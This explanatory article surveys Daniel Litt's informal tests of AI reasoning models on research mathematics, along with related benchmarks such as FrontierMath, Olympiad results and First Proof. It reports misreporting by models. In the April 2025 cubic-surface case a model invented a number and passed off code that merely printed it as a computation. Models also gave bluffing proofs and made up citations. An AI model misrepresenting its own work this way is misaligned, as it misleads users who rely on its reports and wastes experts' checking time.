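# Daniel Litt's tests of AI reasoning models on research mathematics

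## Who Daniel Litt is and how he tests models

Daniel Litt is a mathematician at the University of Toronto who works in algebraic geometry and number theory. Since 2020 he has asked language models mathematical questions and posted the results, mostly in social media threads. Most of these posts are about reasoning models, which are trained to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. OpenAI's o1 and o3 are early examples. Litt asks the models about his own research, problems he has set, and theorems that any specialist in his field knows. He posts both failures and successes.

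People who follow AI read Litt's reports because there are few others like them. Companies choose which mathematical results to announce, and benchmark scores give little idea of what a model is like to work with. Litt has no model to sell, and he can tell whether a page of algebraic geometry is right. *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, described him as having a reputation as a sceptic who pushes back at hype. The research group Epoch AI, which interviewed him in January 2026, called him sometimes sceptical and sometimes enthusiastic, which fits the record better. In August 2026 he conceded a bet against AI mathematics that was due to run until 2030, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. That same month he spoke at a summit on the future of mathematics at OpenAI, which he recounts in *The End of Mathematics*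 (2026).

Newer models have replaced nearly all the ones Litt tried in 2024 and 2025, so his threads from those years are a record of what particular models did when they were new. Litt (2026) has since written, in *A beginning for mathematics*, that AI systems are resolving major open questions autonomously.

### What a research mathematician does

Litt received his doctorate from Stanford in 2015 and was then at Columbia, the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and the University of Georgia before moving to Toronto, according to the University of Toronto's profile *Daniel Litt*. He won a Sloan fellowship, a US award for early-career researchers. The university's notice, *Daniel Litt has been awarded a Sloan Research Fellowship*, credited him with seven new papers in a year and answers to two classical questions.

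Algebraic geometry is the study of the shapes that polynomial equations describe. Number theory is the study of whole numbers and fractions. The two fields meet because mathematicians can ask both what shape an equation's solutions form and which of those solutions are fractions. Litt also draws on topology, the study of the features of a shape that don't change when it is stretched or bent.

A paper in these fields usually has a main theorem and lemmas, the smaller statements that the author proves on the way to it. Lemmas are the easiest part to hand to a model because the statement is already there and only the proof is missing. By then, someone has decided which statement is worth proving, found definitions that make it manageable, and worked through enough examples to believe it. Litt argues that proving theorems cannot be the goal of mathematics, since a computer could deduce theorems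 from the axioms forever, regardless of what they meant.

Litt told Epoch AI that some of the projects he is proudest of began when he noticed something in the literature and worked out its consequences. He rarely solves a problem with a single brilliant idea. More often he has worked on it for months. This is one reason he distrusts contest results as a guide to research. In a July 2025 post that the programmer Willison (2025) copied to his blog, Litt pointed out that competitors at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. Contest problems can also be solved with a limited set of techniques, which is not guaranteed for research problems.

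### The kinds of test

Litt has no fixed battery of tests, but the same few kinds of task keep coming back. He keeps some standard questions whose answers he knows and puts them to each new model. One of them asks for a 2×2 matrix of whole numbers that can be diagonalized over the fractions, and also modulo every prime p, but not over the whole numbers. (To diagonalize a matrix is to change coordinates so that only the entries on the diagonal remain. To work modulo p is to keep only remainders on division by p.) Such matrices exist. The one with rows (0, 2) and (0, 4) will do:

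- Modulo 2 every entry is zero, so the matrix is already diagonal.
- Modulo an odd prime its two eigenvalues, 0 and 4, are different, and that is enough.
- Over the fractions the eigenvalues are different too, but the change of coordinates involves dividing by 2, which the whole numbers do not allow.

The question is a good trap because "no" seems like the natural answer. Litt wrote in April 2025 that models typically "proved" that no such matrix exists. A question like this takes seconds to grade, and asking it of several models gives a rough comparison. The comparison becomes less reliable over time, because a question discussed online can end up in a later model's training data.

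Numerical-answer problems are also quick to grade, because the grader checks only the final number or expression. A correct answer is evidence that the model can find the answer to a hard problem, but much weaker evidence that it can prove it, because a formula guessed from a few small cases earns the same mark as a complete argument.

Exam and homework questions come from Litt's own courses. In April 2025 he used the exam he was giving his students that day. He reads the models' proofs as he would a student's, so gaps count against the model, and the questions test how well it handles a subject's standard techniques. Unlike research questions, though, these problems were designed to be solvable with the course material.

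He also asks models to summarize known proofs. In one case he asked for a sketch of Nicholas Katz's proof of an important case of the p-curvature conjecture, a statement about differential equations. Good expositions of the proof exist, as Litt noted, so the task only requires a model to reproduce the structure of a long published argument. Failure bears directly on whether a researcher can use the model to learn a new area.

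The tests closest to research use lemmas from papers Litt has not yet published. The model cannot retrieve a finished solution from the web, and Litt wants the proof, so a success has some value to him whatever it implies about AI in general. A failure is also informative, at least when the lemma is basic enough that he would expect a good graduate student to prove it.

He sometimes measures how long it takes to get a correct solution from a model when he gives it hints and corrections. One session with OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro took eight hours. The time matters because people may say a model solved a problem even when an expert supplied the idea and spent an afternoon pointing out mistakes. In that case, the expert might have done better alone.

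Litt thinks a partly wrong answer can still be useful. In February 2025, in another post that Willison preserved, he compared a model to a colleague who offers a half-right intuition. The two discuss it, notice what doesn't make sense, and reach something correct, perhaps faster than by reading a difficult fifty-page paper. He found OpenAI's o3-mini-high useful for this, though far less so than an expert colleague.

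### Marginal value over Googling

In April 2025 Litt described his standard of usefulness as marginal value over Googling, meaning what a model adds to research beyond what a web search already gives.

Good homework performance scores low on this measure, because a researcher can usually find the solution to a standard exercise in a textbook, a set of lecture notes or an old forum answer within a few minutes. A model that solves the exercise from scratch may be remarkable engineering, but it helps the researcher about as much as a search engine would. The value can even be negative if the model returns a wrong proof of a fact when a search would have found a correct one. A correct proof of a new lemma scores well even if it is short and unexciting, because no search would have found it.

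Marginal value over Googling is a more useful measure for a working mathematician than for someone trying to forecast AI. It barely changes when a model becomes able to do homework it could not do last year, even though that is a real change in ability. The baseline is also hard to measure. Litt told Epoch AI that he had asked older mathematicians what Google did for their field, and the consensus was that it had raised productivity but that the effect was hard to see when one looked for it.

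### Why checking a proof is slow

A test that asks for a proof is reliable only if someone checks the proof carefully, which is slow even for experts. Litt made this point, without mentioning AI, in a thread of 1 January 2025, which he reposted on Mastodon as littmath. He describes how he and a collaborator, Aaron Landesman, came to believe in mid-2021 that they had proved the Putman–Wieland conjecture.

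The conjecture is about the topology of surfaces. Roughly, it concerns a surface with holes, like that of a pretzel, and a larger surface that wraps around it finitely many times. Twisting the first surface back onto itself moves the loops on the larger one. The conjecture predicts that every nonzero combination of loops has infinitely many images under these twists.

About twenty pages into the write-up, Litt grew worried because the argument proved something stronger than the conjecture, and the literature contained a counterexample to the stronger statement. He found a mistake near the end of the paper that claimed the counterexample, so the proof could still be right. But as he and Landesman improved the argument, it proved things he thought could not be true, so they began rechecking the papers they relied on. They found a false lemma in a reasonably well-cited 2016 paper. Similar versions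 had appeared in four papers, with three different wrong proofs.

Those papers' authors were confident that a repair was possible. Then Litt and Landesman found a counterexample to the main theorem, and the authors agreed that it was wrong. Late in 2021 Litt heard a talk that seemed to supply the missing ingredient, read the relevant paper on the flight home, and found an error in a key lemma. That made six errors in the literature. The Putman–Wieland conjecture was still open when he told the story, although the work had led to two other papers.

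Litt, writing as littmath, was worried by how he had noticed most of the errors. The proofs were very plausible, and he became suspicious because their conclusions were false. One of the false theorems held whenever the numbers involved were small, so the easy examples seemed to confirm it. False conclusions can't expose an erroneous proof of a true theorem, because the theorem's consequences are also true. Litt guessed that a "not insubstantial portion" of the literature consists of true theorems with erroneous proofs.

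The same difficulty arises when a model produces a false proof, meaning a supposedly complete proof that contains a fatal error, whether or not the statement is true. When Litt asks for a proof of a lemma he believes, he can't detect an error from the conclusion, so he must check the argument line by line. He did this himself in the 2025 trials. Formalization, which means writing a proof in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step, would remove much of this work. In a reply under the thread, Litt wrote that he thought mathematics was ultimately heading toward formalization.

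### Limits of the method

Litt chooses the questions, writes the prompts and grades the answers himself, knowing which model produced them. He usually gives a model only a few attempts, and its output varies from one attempt to the next. A failure therefore shows what one user got on a particular day, not the limit of what the model could do. Litt has acknowledged this, telling Epoch AI that he expected the models of January 2026 to settle some mildly interesting conjectures if they had something like a million tries. A correct proof is stronger evidence of what a model can do, since it stays correct however many attempts came before it, but a single proof is little evidence of how reliably the model can produce one.

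Most of Litt's questions come from his own field, where he thinks the models are weaker than elsewhere. A model can write code to search for a counterexample to an inequality, but probably no code would help with a conjecture about the intermediate Jacobian of a cubic threefold, an object studied in his field. A specialist in optimization who ran equally informal tests might well have reported better results. Most of the models he tests are OpenAI's, with Google's Gemini as an occasional comparison, so his threads are a poor basis for ranking companies.

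Litt does not follow a fixed protocol. His questions and hints change from thread to thread, and some threads survive only in excerpts that other writers copied. In the April 2025 thread, he starts by planning to try both o3 and o4-mini, but then mostly describes what "it" did, so readers have to guess which model he meant.

A problem often looks easy once someone has seen the solution, and Litt warned Epoch AI that this invites people to raise the standard whenever a model succeeds. He also suspects that mathematicians misreport how much the models help them, because few run rigorous tests. His own impressions don't come from rigorous tests either. In *Integrating AI tools into day-to-day mathematical work*, his slides for an April 2026 talk, Litt called the capabilities of autonomous systems hard to evaluate meaningfully because of bad incentives and uncertainty about how much of the work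 a model had done alone.

### Trials before reasoning models

Litt began experimenting with models well before they had much to offer a mathematician. In July 2020 he was trying mathematics in AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on OpenAI's language models. In April 2022 he got a correct proof of Fermat's little theorem from GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI had released two years earlier. The theorem says that if p is a prime number and a is any whole number, then p divides aᵖ − a. Textbooks have long included short proofs of it, so GPT-3's proof was no more useful than one found through Google.

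In September 2023 ChatGPT gave Litt a "proof" that the cube root of 27 is irrational, meaning that no fraction equals it. The cube root of 27 is 3. The usual argument of this type works for the cube root of 2. If that root were a fraction a/b in lowest terms, then a³ = 2b³, so a would be even. Writing a = 2c gives b³ = 4c³, so b would be even too, which contradicts the assumption that the fraction was in lowest terms. With 27 in place of 2, a³ = 27b³, so 3 divides a. Writing a = 3c then gives b = c, so the fraction equals 3 and there is no contradiction.

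## First trials of reasoning models, December 2024 to April 2025

OpenAI released the full version of o1 in December 2024. It could already do coursework: Litt later wrote that both o1 and its successor o3-mini did very well on his exam and homework questions. Contest problems that require proofs went much worse. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard, in van Doorn and Buzzard's *Proof or Bluff* (2025), a forum discussion among users of Lean, called the answers he had seen to that December's Putnam problems "abysmal". (The Putnam is a North American contest for undergraduates.)

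### o3-mini-high and a quintic equation

On 1 February 2025 Litt posted a thread about o3-mini-high, which is o3-mini on its longest reasoning setting. He found it better than o1. It solved numerical-answer problems in arithmetic geometry, where his two fields overlap, that no earlier model had solved.

The same model also gave a formula in radicals for the roots of x⁵ − x − 1, meaning one that uses only whole numbers, arithmetic, and square, cube and higher roots. This polynomial is a standard example of one that has no such formula.

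Galois theory attaches to each polynomial a group of permutations of its roots, namely those that preserve every algebraic relation between them. A formula in radicals exists only if this group breaks up into commutative pieces. For x⁵ − x − 1 the group is S₅, which contains all 120 permutations of the five roots. One can prove this by looking at the polynomial modulo two primes:

1. Modulo 5, (r + 1)⁵ equals r⁵ + 1, so if r is a root then r + 1 is a root too. The roots are therefore r, r + 1, r + 2, r + 3 and r + 4. If the polynomial had a factor of degree d, with d between 1 and 4, the sum of that factor's roots would be dr plus a whole number, and r itself would have to be one of the remainders 0 to 4. But a⁵ = a for each of those remainders, so a⁵ − a − 1 is −1 and never 0. The polynomial does not factor modulo 5, and it follows that the group contains a permutation that cycles all five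 roots.
2. Modulo 2, the polynomial factors as (x² + x + 1)(x³ + x² + 1), and neither factor breaks up further. So the group also contains a permutation that swaps two roots and cycles the other three. Applying it three times undoes the cycle and leaves only the swap.
3. A cycle of all five roots and a single swap generate every permutation of the five.

S₅ does not break up into commutative pieces, because it can only be divided at A₅, the group of 60 even permutations, which is not commutative and cannot be divided further. The mistake could also have been caught with a calculator, since the polynomial's only real root is about 1.1673 and no formula in radicals evaluates to it.

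Litt still found "genuine usefulness" in o3-mini-high. In the post that Willison preserved, Litt compared the model to a half-right colleague and added that its knowledge was much broader than a colleague's. To use it this way, a person has to notice its mistakes. Litt knows that the quintic has no solution in radicals, but a student who didn't know this might have copied the formula down.

That month he also posted two threads about Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes a report on what it finds. Deep Research is a more direct alternative to Googling than o3-mini-high was.

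### A FrontierMath answer that can be guessed

Litt's thread of 8 March 2025 was about FrontierMath, a benchmark that Epoch AI built from hundreds of original problems. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Every answer is a number or other object that a program can compare with the correct one. OpenAI had reported that o3-mini-high solved more than 32% of the problems when it could run Python code. In Epoch AI's own test, the model solved 11%.

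Litt had contributed to the benchmark, and one of his problems shows why such scores are hard to interpret. It starts from a question Jakob Steiner posed in 1848: how many conics (curves with an equation of degree two, such as ellipses and hyperbolas) are tangent to five given conics in general position? Tangency to each given conic is an equation of degree six, so Steiner first thought the answer was 6⁵ = 7776. But an infinite family of degenerate conics also satisfies all five equations, and in 1864 Michel Chasles showed that the true number is 3264 (Schildkraut and Zhao 2020).

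Litt's version replaces ordinary numbers with remainders modulo a prime p. For large p there are still 3264 tangent conics, but most have coefficients in a larger number system that contains the remainders. Raising the coefficients to the p-th power permutes the 3264 conics, and each cycle of this permutation counts as one component. The problem is to find the average number of components, over all choices of the five conics, as p tends to infinity.

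The formula for this problem in *Supplementary Data 2 Sample Problems in FrontierMath* could be read as counting only the tangent conics whose coefficients are themselves remainders modulo p, and the average of that count tends to 1. The next sentence specifies "the average number of components", which gives the intended and much more interesting answer.

As p grows, the permutation behaves like a random element of the problem's Galois group. If that group contains every permutation of the 3264 conics, the answer is the average number of cycles in a random permutation of n objects, with n = 3264. If each object is given a share of 1/k, where k is the length of its cycle, the shares in each cycle add up to 1, so the total of all the shares is the number of cycles. In a random permutation, the cycle containing a given object is equally likely to have any length from 1 to n, so the object's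 average share is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)/n. The average number of cycles is n times this, or 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is about 8.67 for n = 3264.

The same calculation works for the polynomial x³ − 2, whose group contains all six permutations of its roots. It has three factors modulo one sixth of primes, two modulo half of them and one modulo the remaining third, so the average is 11/6, or 1 + 1/2 + 1/3. The polynomial x³ − x² − 2x + 1 looks similar, but its group has only three elements. It has three factors modulo a third of primes and one modulo the rest, so the average is 5/3. Finding the right average therefore requires knowing the group, and for the conics the hard part is proving what the group is.

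A solver can skip that part and reach 8.67 without proving anything about conics. The number 3264 is famous among geometers. The conics have no obvious relation to one another, so it is natural to guess that the group contains every permutation, and the average number of cycles is then a textbook fact. If the solver wrongly guessed that the group contains only the even permutations, confusing the same two kinds of group that distinguish the two cubics above, the average would change by less than one ten-millionth.

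Another FrontierMath contributor, commenting on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, said Litt had written that he had not fully internalized the requirement that problems be guess-proof. That contributor had treated it as a central constraint when writing problems, so the benchmark probably mixes problems that are easy to guess with problems that are not. Buzzard thought the requirement was very hard to meet. He compared it to asking mathematicians for an amazing compression algorithm, in which one number has to show that a long chain of reasoning is correct.

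Results on proofs from the same months support Litt's and Buzzard's doubts. Floris van Doorn reported in the Lean discussion that publicly available reasoning models had averaged under 2 points out of 42 on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, where graders read the whole argument. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then just released, scored about 25% soon afterwards. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, by a former Olympiad silver medallist, reports that o3-mini-high did somewhat worse on problems from a Hungarian school competition than the writer had in ninth grade.

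Guessing probably doesn't fully explain the gap between the scores and users' experience. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician for the benchmark, replied in the comments that OpenAI's 32% came from a run with far more reasoning than the public could buy. He had read the model's working from that run and found it fairly good at catching its own errors and backtracking. Some of the gap therefore came from the extra computation. The scores were also affected by errors in the problems, which nobody could allow for at the time. Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026.

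### o3 and o4-mini, April 2025

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in mid-April 2025, and on 17 April Litt assessed them task by task. He thought o4-mini-high might be slightly better than o3 at proving standard facts, but he wasn't confident.

The model again did well on coursework. Based on that day's exam and some of the semester's homework, it would certainly have passed and might have earned an A. But a few of its proofs contained bluffs, which Litt took more seriously than the grade. He considers bluffing a bad sign for research potential because it is "not truth-seeking".

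He was most impressed by how it used tools to find examples. On his standard question about a matrix that can be diagonalized over the fractions and modulo every prime but not over the whole numbers, the model found a correct example instead of giving a false proof that none exists. To build one by hand, one can start with the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 2). It multiplies the vector (1, 0) by 0 and the vector (1, 2) by 2, so any diagonalization has to use these two directions as its axes. Diagonalizing it over the whole numbers would require the two vectors to have determinant 1 or −1, but their determinant is 2. The diagonalization also fails modulo 2, but modulo no other prime. Doubling every entry gives the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0, 4), which still can't be diagonalized over the whole numbers because it has the same two directions, but is zero modulo 2 and therefore already diagonal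 there. A computer can find an example without this construction by trying all 6,561 2×2 matrices with whole-number entries from −4 to 4.

By contrast, the model used code misleadingly on a question about cubic surfaces. A smooth cubic surface contains 27 lines, and Litt asked about the statistics of these lines when the surface is random and defined over a finite field. As with the conics, the answer comes from a random element of a group. Here the group is W(E₆), which consists of the 51,840 permutations of the lines that preserve which lines meet. The model correctly identified this group, as earlier models had. It then made up a number, wrote code that amounted to printing it, and presented it as the result of a computation. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also given an invented answer. A program could have done the real calculation in seconds by running through all 51,840 permutations. Users would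 have had to read the code to see that it hadn't done so.

When Litt asked the model for comments on his latest paper, he was "very underwhelmed". It invented several results and got the outlines of arguments wrong, and some of its comments didn't seem to refer to anything in the paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to do much better at this.

The model also could not reliably state Nicholas Katz's theorem on p-curvature, and it never summarized the proof correctly. The p-curvature conjecture predicts that all solutions of a linear differential equation are algebraic, meaning that they satisfy polynomial equations, exactly when the equation has a full set of solutions modulo p for all but finitely many primes p. For example, the equation y′ = y has the solution eˣ, which is not algebraic. Modulo p, differentiating any polynomial p times gives zero, because each coefficient is multiplied by p consecutive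 whole numbers, one of which is divisible by p. Differentiating a solution of y′ = y leaves it unchanged, so the only polynomial solution modulo p is zero. Katz proved the conjecture for Gauss–Manin connections, the equations that describe how certain integrals vary across a family of shapes.

Some arguments for standard facts from representation theory were excellent and some were nonsense. A representation of a finite group G assigns to each element of G an invertible matrix acting on a space V, so that products in G correspond to products of matrices. It is irreducible if no smaller nonzero subspace of V is preserved by all the matrices. Litt asked for a proof that, over the complex numbers, the dimension of an irreducible representation divides the number of elements of G. For instance, the group of six permutations of three objects has irreducible representations of dimensions 1, 1 and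 2, which all divide 6.

The usual proof relies on algebraic integers, which are the roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients and leading coefficient 1. Sums and products of algebraic integers are algebraic integers, and a fraction that is an algebraic integer must be a whole number. In the proof, n is the dimension of V, and χ(g) is the trace of the matrix of g, the sum of its diagonal entries.

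1. Some power of g is the identity, so χ(g) is a sum of roots of unity and therefore an algebraic integer.
2. Take a conjugacy class C, which is a set of elements g that are all related by a change of viewpoint within G, and add up their matrices. The sum commutes with every matrix in the representation. Since V is irreducible, the sum must be a single number ω(C) times the identity matrix. Comparing traces gives n·ω(C) = |C|·χ(g), where |C| is the number of elements in C.
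3. The product of two of these class sums is a combination of class sums with whole-number coefficients. This makes ω(C) an eigenvalue of a matrix of whole numbers, so it is an algebraic integer as well.
4. A standard identity says that χ(g)·χ(g⁻¹), added up over all g in G, equals |G|. Group the terms by conjugacy class and divide by n. The result is that |G|/n is the sum of ω(C)·χ(g⁻¹) over the classes, with one g taken from each. Every term is an algebraic integer, so the fraction |G|/n is one too, and it must be a whole number.

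The model first produced several wrong "elementary" arguments. It later mentioned algebraic integers, but Litt never got a correct proof from it, which surprised him because the proof is so easy to find online. He judged the model by how much it added over Googling, and here it was less useful than a search.

It handled a difficult theorem of Jean-Pierre Serre somewhat better. A representation is semisimple if it splits completely into irreducible ones, and the tensor product is a standard way of multiplying two representations. Over a field where a prime p equals 0, the tensor product of two semisimple representations can fail to be semisimple, but Serre proved that it is semisimple if their dimensions add up to less than p + 2. Earlier models had produced unrequested elementary proofs of results like this, all of them wrong. This one recognized the theorem and cited Serre. When Litt asked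 it to sketch the proof, it produced nonsense, as earlier models had.

Finally, Litt asked for proofs of a few basic lemmas from a paper he was writing. All of them were fatally flawed.

### The Berkeley meeting

A month later, o4-mini got a very different reception at a meeting in Berkeley. Epoch AI brought mathematicians there on 17 and 18 May 2025 to write the last problems for a harder tier of FrontierMath, according to Math Scholar's *New AI stuns mathematicians with its problem-solving skill*. Thirty attended, according to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, and each problem that o4-mini failed to solve earned its author $7,500. Ken Ono, a number theorist at the University of Virginia, gave it what he considered a good PhD-level problem. He watched it read the literature for two minutes, work through a simpler version and solve the full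 problem, all in about ten minutes. "That's what a scientist does," he said. The group eventually found ten problems that the model could not solve.

Differences in what people asked the models to do may partly explain why the two accounts differ. FrontierMath problems need answers that a program can check, so everyone at Berkeley was writing questions with a definite final answer. Ono's was one of these, and o4-mini finished by announcing that it had computed "the mystery number" itself. Scientific American reported that the solution was correct but did not specify whether Ono had checked the argument or only the number. Litt mostly asked for proofs and summaries of proofs, where a good guess is not enough and one false step ruins the answer. His matrix question was closer to the Berkeley format, and o3 or o4-mini impressed him on that one too.

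The format of the question can't explain everything, since the model also invented an answer to the cubic-surface question, which had a definite one. Subject matter probably played a part. Litt told Epoch AI in January 2026 that when he asks a model to prove something in algebraic geometry, it mostly looks for the statement or something close to it in the literature and then adds one or two steps of reasoning. On combinatorics questions, he saw more of a real attempt to solve the problem. A number theory problem with a relevant literature and a simpler version to practise on would suit such a model better than an unpublished lemma from Litt's own paper.

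Yang Hui He, a mathematician at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences and one of the enthusiasts at Berkeley, said that o4-mini did what a very good graduate student would do and more. But he worried that people would trust it too much. He said it had mastered "proof by intimidation", because it stated everything so confidently that people would be afraid to object.

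## False proofs, the cost of checking and a forecast that was too low, July 2025 to February 2026

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Neither solved problem 6, and Litt wanted to know whether they had submitted wrong answers or admitted that they had no solution.

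Sheryl Hsu, one of the three researchers behind OpenAI's model, said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that the model ended with "No answer" even after the team had spent a lot of computing power on the problem. Google's model, a version of Gemini Deep Think, seems to have got the problem wrong. Its developers said it started from a false hypothesis about the answer and never recovered, according to *Gemini Deep Think learns math, wins gold medal at International Math Olympiad*.

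The problem is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid except for exactly one square in each row and each column. The obvious arrangement leaves the diagonal bare and takes 4,048 tiles, but the right answer is 2,112. A solver that assumes the diagonal arrangement is best will spend all its effort trying to prove something false. On a 4 × 4 grid, the diagonal arrangement takes six tiles, but five are enough if the bare squares are the second in row 1, the fourth in row 2, the first in row 3 and the third in row 4. A 2 × 2 tile then fits in the middle, with four dominoes around it like a pinwheel.

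Epoch AI argued in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. Each model therefore faced only one problem that was clearly beyond it, which is very little evidence about its candour.

The version of Deep Think that Google sold to the public did not reliably admit failure. For Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google commissioned, testers gave it two problems from the 2024 Olympiad ten times each, and it never solved either. In one, a snail has to cross a board of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns with hidden monsters on it. Every row except the first and last has one monster, and no column has more than one. A monster sends the snail back to the start, but the snail remembers where the monster was. Surprisingly, three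 attempts are enough to guarantee a crossing. Deep Think answered "three" in four of its ten runs, which a benchmark that grades only the final number would have marked correct, but its reasoning was completely wrong each time. It sent the snail down two neighbouring columns and then argued that some third attempt must work, without ever describing the route.

### What a false proof costs

Noam Brown, another member of OpenAI's Olympiad team, told Sequoia Capital that mathematicians often found reasoning models valuable but complained that the models gave very convincing wrong answers when they couldn't find the right ones. The mathematicians had to read all of such an answer to see whether an inequality had been flipped somewhere.

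This reading time can outweigh the help. Suppose a mathematician needs five hours to prove a lemma alone and two hours to check a model's proof, and does the work alone whenever the model fails. These numbers are only an illustration:

| Model | Expected hours per lemma |
|---|---|
| No model | 5 |
| Right 30% of the time, never admits failure | 2 + 0.7 × 5 = 5.5 |
| Right 30% of the time, always admits failure | 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 5 = 4.1 |
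| Right 15% of the time, always admits failure | 0.15 × 2 + 0.85 × 5 = 4.55 |

The model that always offers a proof wastes half an hour per lemma, although it solves almost a third of them, while a model half as strong that flags its failures saves time. With these numbers, a model that always offers a proof has to be right more than 40% of the time to save time, since checking takes 40% as long as doing the work. The proofs of Litt's own lemmas in April 2025 were all fatally flawed, and at that rate the model would add two hours per lemma. Flagging failures matters less for very strong models. If a model is right 90% of the time, leaving its failures unflagged adds only 12 minutes per lemma.

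The calculation leaves out any useful idea that a failed proof may contain, as Litt said of his half-right colleague, in which case the two hours are not all wasted. It also assumes that the checker always finds the error. Litt described to Epoch AI what could happen if the error is missed. A graduate student who is stuck gets a model to write a nonsense proof of the key step, and the resulting paper is 99% correct but has no value.

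Citations also need checking. The mathematician Paata Ivanisvili tested Deep Think for Epoch AI on eight problems from his own research. On six of them, it cited work that did not exist or did not contain the claimed result, and he concluded that he would have to check every reference by hand. GPT-5 Pro did substantially better on the same problems.

### Nonsense about the Hodge conjecture

Litt also saw the burden of checking in papers by strangers. The Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize problems, predicts which topological features of a shape defined by polynomial equations come from smaller shapes also defined by such equations. Amateurs used to leave it alone, he told Epoch AI, because they couldn't write anything comprehensible about it, but frontier models can.

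Litt counted the papers that mentioned the conjecture in their title or abstract in the algebraic geometry section of the preprint server arXiv. From mid-June to the end of July 2025, seven of the nine he found were nonsense. In September and October there were 12 or 13, and all but one were nonsense, with about six repeat offenders. He inferred from the writing style that language models had written them, but said he could not prove it. The counts come from a single famous problem of the kind that attracts cranks, so they are weak evidence about the rest of the literature.

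The increase in reading time may matter more than the numbers. Litt said he used to spot nonsense in ten seconds but now needed a few minutes. One paper had a reasonable and interesting introduction, and he had to read to the middle to find statements that made no sense. Litt thought such papers were adding to a refereeing crisis, since mathematicians already write more than anyone can referee carefully, although a few minutes is not much for one expert.

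### Eight hours with GPT-5 Pro

A counterexample is usually much easier to check than a proof, so a model's false claims do less harm when it is searching for a counterexample. Litt spent eight hours trying to get GPT-5 Pro, which OpenAI released in August 2025, to find a simple counterexample without hints. The model could find it when given a one-sentence hint.

At the time this looked like a limit on what the model could do alone. Litt later took the same result as evidence for automation. If the model needed only a one-sentence hint, a program might generate many possible hints and try each one, without a person having to go through the failed attempts. How convincing this is depends on the hint. Someone who already knows the counterexample can remove most of the difficulty with one sentence that says where to look. A program can try every plausible place if there are a few dozen, but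 if there are millions, finding the right one is the hard part of the problem.

### What benchmarks measure

Litt was still sceptical about the models' ideas when Epoch AI interviewed him in January 2026. He asked models for ideas whenever he started on an open problem, and the answers were "almost always nonsense". He could not remember one for a deep problem that had seemed plausible even at first glance. He thought the open problems that AI had solved by then were about as hard as middling or easy Olympiad problems.

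Models remained weak in algebraic geometry, Litt's field. He would have liked to run one in a loop, telling it to look for interesting examples of some phenomenon and keep track of what it had tried. This failed essentially every time, because the models could not work through even one interesting example. They were better than he was at proving inequalities, and when he needed one he now began by having a model write code to explore it. Models also beat Google at some literature searches, but he doubted that better searches raised a mathematician's productivity by more than a percent or two, because the main bottleneck was having a good idea, not finding a lemma in a paper.

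These judgments seem hard to reconcile with the models' scores on FrontierMath, but Litt argued that the same question tests different things in people and in models. Someone working on a hard problem usually doesn't know all the relevant literature. They have to realize that a certain intermediate fact would help, guess that it is true, and then prove it or find it in the literature, which takes a lot of reasoning. A model that has memorized the literature already knows the fact. So a person who matched a model's score would probably be a very successful researcher, even though the model is not.

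Problem writers for FrontierMath's easier tiers had rated each problem from 1 to 5 for how much background knowledge, precise execution and creativity it required. In Epoch AI's data, Deep Think did worse on problems with higher ratings for background (a correlation of −0.22) and precision (−0.24). The correlation with creativity was −0.09, which could be due to chance.

One sample problem can be solved with a known result instead of a new idea. The problem describes a procedure without naming it, but a solver who recognizes it as the "stack-sorting map" can take a formula from a 2020 paper and finish with a straightforward computation. Deep Think sometimes did this, although it credited the formula to the wrong paper. In other runs it worked out small cases and guessed the formula from the pattern, much as a solver could guess the answer to Litt's problem about conics.

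The correlations modestly support Litt's view, with the largest accounting for about 6% of the variation in results. The creativity ratings may also be inaccurate, because an author can think a problem needs a new idea when that idea is already in a paper they haven't read. Some cases also don't fit Litt's view. Dan Romik, the other mathematician who tested Deep Think for Epoch AI, wrote a problem that he thought needed original thinking. The older o3-mini had solved it, to his amazement, but Deep Think did not.

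### First Proof

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians ran a test much closer to Litt's own. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) posed ten questions from their unfinished work, most of them lemmas from larger papers. Each had a proof of about five pages or less that had never appeared online or in a talk. The mathematicians posted their proofs in encrypted form, invited anyone to try the questions, and released the key about a week later, on 13 February.

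Question 6 is one of the easier ones to state. Suppose each point of a network has a number, and we add up the squared differences along all the links. A set of points is ε-light if, whatever the numbers are, the links inside the set contribute at most a fraction ε of the total. The question is whether there is a positive constant c such that every network of n points contains an ε-light set of at least cεn points. A much larger set can't be guaranteed, because when every pair of points is linked, a set of two or more points is ε-light exactly when it has at most εn points.

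Abouzaid and colleagues did not call their questions a benchmark, because ten was too few and they had no formal grading scheme. In preliminary tests, they gave GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think one attempt each with no follow-up, and reported that the best public systems struggled with many of the questions.

Litt expected AI to solve two or three of the ten questions. Six to eight now appear to have been solved. OpenAI used an internal model and thought its proofs for questions 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 were probably correct. Google DeepMind used Aletheia, a scaffold (software that makes a model repeatedly attempt, criticize and revise its work). Most of the experts the company consulted accepted its proofs for 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10, though they disagreed about 8. Neither list includes 1 or 3.

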